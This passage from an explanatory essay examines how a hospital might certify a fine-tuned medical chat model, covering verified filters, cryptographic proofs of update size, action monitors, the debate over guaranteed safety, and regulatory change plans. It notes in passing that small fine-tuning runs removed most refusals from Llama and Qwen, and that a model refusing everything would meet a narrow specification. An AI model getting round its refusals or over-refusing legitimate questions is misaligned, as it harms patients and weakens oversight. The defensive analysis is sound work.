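The hospital would gain less from this because LoRA can change every entry of a weight matrix. A stored result is also exact only while the input to its layer stays the same. Inputs change after the first updated layer, so a sound method has to account for changed inputs as well as changed weights. The property concerns small changes to images, so faster verification would not by itself guarantee anything about refusals.

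### Certifying a filter instead of the chat model

The hospital could instead put a separate filter in front of its chat model to block harmful requests. Fine-tuning the chat model doesn't change the filter's weights, so a proof about what the filter blocks would still hold after each update, as long as the hospital didn't change the filter.

Kezins and colleagues tried to prove that filters catch toxic text. They built three filters, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified only the last layer of each. They ran 10,000 toxic examples through each filter, recorded the internal state just before the last layer, and drew a tight box around the recorded states. The last layer computes a weighted sum, so the lowest score in the box is easy to find. If that score is above the filter's threshold, the filter flags everything in the box.

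None of the boxes passed for any filter. Kezins and colleagues call these failures safety holes, but a failing point may not correspond to any text a person could write, and they have no way to convert such points back into words. For Llama, the single box contained only 23 percent of new toxic examples, so even a successful proof would have left most toxic text uncovered. The researchers also modelled toxic text as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. This gave coverage of 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT, but these figures hold only if the model of toxic text is accurate.

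*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies a filter while the model is writing. The filter scores each completed claim, and the software generates the claim again if its risk is too high. The method uses a sample of requests to calculate an upper limit on the remaining risk at a chosen confidence level. Risk is defined as one minus the filter's own probability that an answer is safe, so a dangerous dose that the filter rates as safe adds little to the limit. The limit also depends on what the chat model tends to write, so the hospital would have to recalculate it after each update.

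### Proving that an update was small

A regulator might want evidence that the hospital changed its model only in a permitted way, while the hospital wants to keep its weights private. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) offers cryptographic proofs meant to meet both needs. The original developer and the hospital each publish a commitment, a short code that ties them to a specific set of weights without revealing it. The hospital then proves that the difference between the two models is small, is low-rank (as in LoRA) or affects only a few weights.

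To prove that an update is low-rank, the method turns each matrix of changes into a polynomial and checks the claimed structure at a random point. A false claim has almost no chance of passing. In tests, the check rejected all 500 rank-16 updates that were presented as rank 8. The researchers also ran the whole system on GPT-2 (124 million weights) after LoRA fine-tuning. Preparing the proof took about six minutes, and checking it took 10.5 milliseconds. The prototype simulated part of the cryptography, so a real version might need a different amount of time or computing power.

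The proof of small distance is weaker than the theorem in the paper suggests. It gives every weight change a random plus or minus sign, adds the changes up, and checks that the total stays below a threshold. The experiments use 40 such totals and an error of 0.005, and at those settings the published formula sets the threshold at 4.4 times the permitted distance. If someone changed a single weight by four times the permitted distance, every total would be plus or minus four times that distance, and all 40 checks would pass. According to the theorem, an update that passes should almost never exceed about 1.35 times the permitted distance.

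The test results don't fit the formula either. The researchers report that the check caught 498 of 500 updates that were 1.5 times the length limit and spread evenly over the weights. At the published threshold, it should have caught only about 13 percent of them, so the experiment presumably used a stricter threshold.

Even a correct proof of this kind wouldn't show that the model still refuses harmful requests. Shang and colleagues state that their system constrains how the weights change rather than how the model behaves, and they recommend combining it with safety tests. A low-rank update can be any size. The Llama model that lost many of its refusals after LoRA training on Alpaca would have passed a correctly performed rank check, because LoRA updates are low-rank. To connect the change in weights to behaviour, the hospital would need a proof that its weights lie inside a certified box.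 Shang and colleagues cover three kinds of update, but a box constraint isn't one of them.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to provide quantitative guarantees with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves, possibly with a probability of error, that the AI meets the specification. For the hospital, a full world model would have to predict what patients do after reading an answer.

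Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof covers the symbols in a formal model and not the world itself. He argued that the most worrying threats involve bodies and societies too complicated to model well, and that nobody can measure their starting conditions precisely enough. This is a serious objection to guarantees about what patients will do. It has less force against a narrower guarantee about which texts a language model produces, because the weights fully determine the probability of each text.

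*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a perfect filter, one that blocks everything forbidden and nothing else, exists only if an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden, because the filter would itself be such an algorithm. For some rules, such as a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run, no algorithm can decide every case. Any filter that catches every violation of such a rule must also block infinitely many acceptable texts.

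The theorem doesn't show that filters often fail, and Amer and colleagues state that it sets no minimum average error rate. It also doesn't rule out a perfect filter for answers of limited length, because a finite list of forbidden answers is decidable in principle. The hospital caps the length of its answers, so its problem is practical. People disagree about which answers belong on the list, and nobody could write them all down.

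The two sides also agree on more than their titles suggest. Amer and colleagues advise policymakers to state a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker, which is close to the quantitative bound that Dalrymple and colleagues want. Amer and colleagues put more weight on the drawbacks of caution. A model that refused everything would meet a specification that counts only harmful answers, so the hospital would also need to limit refusals of legitimate questions.

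Some of the hospital's rules don't depend on interpreting text. Suppose the chat model can also send repeat prescriptions through the hospital's software. A monitor could block every prescription without a doctor's signature, whatever the model writes. Amer and colleagues show that exact enforcement is possible when a monitor observes every action, can stop it, and can determine whether the rule forbids it. Such a rule also holds after any fine-tuning, which makes it the strongest guarantee available to the hospital, but it doesn't cover bad advice.

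BEAVER's bounds for a model with 70 billion weights answer a different doubt, that language models are simply too large for sound verification.

### Proofs written by AI

If AI systems can write long proofs, they might make some of these certificates practical. The hospital wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a small, separate program can check each step. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses this approach. A language model tries to write a proof, and the proof checker Rocq rejects any proof of a false statement. But those proofs are about ordinary programs rather than neural networks.

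Some neural-network verifiers also produce proofs that a trusted checker can examine, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes. Conventional verification software, not a language model, writes these proofs, and their size limits their use. Neither work uses an AI to write a machine-checked proof about how a trained network behaves.

Combining the two is plausible, but much of a proof about eight billion specific weights would be arithmetic, and even a clever author couldn't eliminate all of it. AI might help more by inventing methods for calculating tighter bounds and proving once that those methods are sound. Ordinary software could then apply them to each model. A checker still couldn't verify that the specification captures what the hospital means by harm.

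### Sharing the work between certificates and tests

Medical regulators already have a format for updates that manufacturers plan in advance. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published joint principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, plans should be focused and bounded, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for the whole life of the product. In the FDA's version, a manufacturer describes the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

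The hospital's assistant may fall under these rules, depending on its medical purpose, but the format would suit it either way. The plan might permit a new LoRA adapter every month, trained on consultations from the same clinics, with the original weights frozen. It would set limits on harmful answers and unnecessary refusals before anyone sees the new model.

Certificates could cover the parts of the system that are small or easy to specify. A certified box could limit how far the weights of the classifier that screens patients' messages may change, and "bounded" would then mean exactly that those weights are inside the box. A monitor could enforce the rule about signatures. For the chat model itself, the hospital can't adequately judge safety from the rank of the update or the model's distance from its original weights.

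Tests would have to cover the rest. After each update, the hospital would send the new model fresh harmful requests, questions about dosing, and legitimate questions that sound alarming. For a few critical requests with short answers, it could also calculate bounds with BEAVER. If the new model failed, the hospital would keep the previous version in service while staff repaired the new one. Staff would also use reports from patients and doctors to add requests to the next round, since even a well-planned set of tests will miss some.

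Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented them for the initial assessment. On the separate question of who is responsible for a modified general-purpose model, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that whoever modifies the model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

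The hospital's fine-tuning would fall far below that threshold. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 5 trillion. Three passes over 8,000 consultations of 500 tokens each come to 12 million tokens, less than 1/400,000 of that. The threshold may be a reasonable way to assign legal duties, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning is safe, since 100 harmless examples were enough to remove most of Qwen's refusals.
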